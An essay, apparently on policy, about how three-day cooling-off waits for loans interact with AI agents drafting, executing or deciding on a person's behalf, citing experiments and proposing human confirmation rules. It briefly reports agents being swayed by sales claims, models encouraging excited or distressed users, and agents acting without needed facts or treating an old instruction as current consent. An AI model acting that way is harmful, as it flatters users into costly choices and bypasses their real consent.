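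Thirty people made the same kind of choice for comparison. An added line made them about 10 percentage points more likely to choose a product, and a lower price had a similar effect. The agents often reacted three to ten times as strongly, with some effects exceeding 90 points. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less easily swayed.

A salesman who tells customers that a deal ends today can make the same claim on a web page for their agents. A three-day wait might weaken the claim, because if the deal is still available afterward, the claim was false, but the agent would have to reopen the page and notice. In Cherep and colleagues' experiment, agents had to choose one of two products and each trial ended at the cart, so the results can't show whether an agent would decline to buy, return after a wait or cancel.

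### A loan with a three-day wait

Suppose a woman comes home from a party on Saturday night determined to invest $15,000 of borrowed money in a friend's restaurant. The law makes the lender wait until Tuesday and pay out only if it receives a confirmation then.

She might use AI only to draft, letting a language model fill in the application and make the case for investing, then decide on Tuesday whether to confirm. The wait can still have most of its effect, since she is still the one who calms down, thinks it over and perhaps hears that the friend is about to lose the lease. Saturday's draft is the weak point, because a model may encourage an excited user, as most of Shin and colleagues' models encouraged distressed users. If she rereads the draft on Tuesday, she'll find an argument written for her Saturday mood, so she would do better to start a new conversation.

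Alternatively, she tells an agent on Saturday to get the loan. It applies, waits, and confirms on Tuesday while she is at work.

Suppose 30 of 100 people in her position no longer want the loan by Tuesday. Without agents, those 30 do nothing, and another 10 who still want the money never get round to confirming, so the lender makes 60 loans. If everyone's agent confirms automatically, the 30 who have changed their minds must stop their agents. If half of them do, the lender makes 85 loans. Of the 25 extra loans, 10 go to people who still want the money and 15 to people who no longer do.

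She could also leave the decision itself to the agent. Suppose it manages her household money, predicts on Saturday that she will run short before payday, and applies for a loan. She isn't in a hot state about the loan because she doesn't know about it. The wait could still prevent a mistake if a client pays her on Monday and the agent checks her account before confirming. It may not check, since the agents in Lin and colleagues' experiments often acted before they had the facts they needed.

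The table marks each entry as evidence or inference. "Evidence" means researchers have observed the effect in people or models, though not with a loan like this one.

| Mechanism | AI drafts, she decides | She instructs, the agent carries it out | The agent decides and carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot state | Evidence: people sometimes choose differently after a delay, though the experiments conflict. | Inference: her excitement may fade, but the order stands unless she has to confirm it. | Inference: waiting won't cool the agent if its context stays the same. |
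| Present bias | Inference: the wait helps little if the money arrives as soon as she confirms. | Inference: the money is less tempting when she orders it three days ahead, if no other lender pays sooner. | Inference: waiting won't make the agent more patient unless the terms change. |
| Hassle | Inference: the forms take less effort, but she still has to come back. | Inference: almost none is left, so hardly anyone drops out through neglect. | Inference: none is left for her. |
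| New information | Evidence: some women in Utah and buyers in Victoria learned something useful while they could still withdraw. | Evidence: agents often misjudge whether old information is still good. | Evidence: agents often act without a decisive record. |
| Deliberation | Evidence: people who had an hour with a choice in mind scheduled their chores differently. | Inference: she can think again, but has to act to stop the loan. | Evidence: more reasoning improves some answers and entrenches others, and it can happen without a wait. |

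The entries on present bias support having the agent carry out her order. If she can't change the order after Saturday, she has chosen three days before any money arrives, so present bias affects her choice less. But this arrangement is the worst one for a decision made in a hot state, because it locks in what she wanted after the party.

### Who has to confirm, and when

An AI agent doesn't stop an excited person from telling it to take out a loan, and may make this easier, since she can do it in one sentence at two in the morning. If a legislature wants the wait to outlast her mood, it has to bar the loan unless she personally confirms it after the wait. An instruction on Saturday to "confirm it for me on Tuesday" shouldn't count, because she gave it while still in that mood.

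*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents, each lacking a fact that its task requires. An agent can search old records for the fact or ask the one busy person they all share, and it can do other work while it waits for an answer.

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the fact is in the records, and that each search has a 50 percent chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 30 percent chance of succeeding. Each failure makes it less likely that the fact is there, so the second search has a 21 percent chance and the third about 14 percent. Eventually, interrupting the person makes more sense than searching again. If a search succeeds after the agent has asked, the agent withdraws the question.

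Searching the records works well for a fact such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept, but badly for consent. A search of the woman's messages would turn up Saturday's order, and the agent might take this as her answer and withdraw the question. In the model, the chance that Saturday's records contain her wish on Tuesday should be zero, so the agent's only option is to ask her.

The model also counts every period of delay as a cost. In simulations, Wang and colleagues' method cut total costs by 18 to 31 percent on average compared with common rules for when to ask. Those savings assume that the person's answers are always correct, but waiting periods exist because a person's first answer may be wrong. Someone who gets ten such requests a day may also approve them without reading.

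The right moment to ask a borrower to confirm a loan depends on which mechanism the law relies on. If the lender asks too early, she may still be excited. If it asks when the money is available, present bias returns. Like the woman who took 80 today over 100 next week, she may confirm a loan she would turn down if the money were two days away. A law could therefore have her confirm on Tuesday and receive the money on Thursday, though people with urgent bills would have to wait two more days.

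The lender also has to know that the borrower herself is confirming. An agent with access to her accounts could press the button on a website for her. A phone call or a visit to a branch would be harder to delegate, but the hassle would again deter borrowers who would have gained from the loan. A short call may be a reasonable compromise for a large loan.

Her agent could still help on Tuesday by finding the monthly repayment, checking for cheaper offers and asking whether anything has changed at the restaurant. It would do better not to repeat what she said on Saturday, because a reminder of the party might revive her enthusiasm.

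Having to confirm every decision an agent makes would defeat the purpose of having the agent. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee faced a similar problem with trading programs. It questioned whether a program should ever execute a large order far below the market price "without a pause for human review", though it did not propose that people approve every trade. A household agent could follow a similar rule, buying groceries by itself but stopping before it borrows more than a set amount or signs something that its owner can't cancel. The owner would then need to see the figures behind the decision and have much longer than five seconds to review them.
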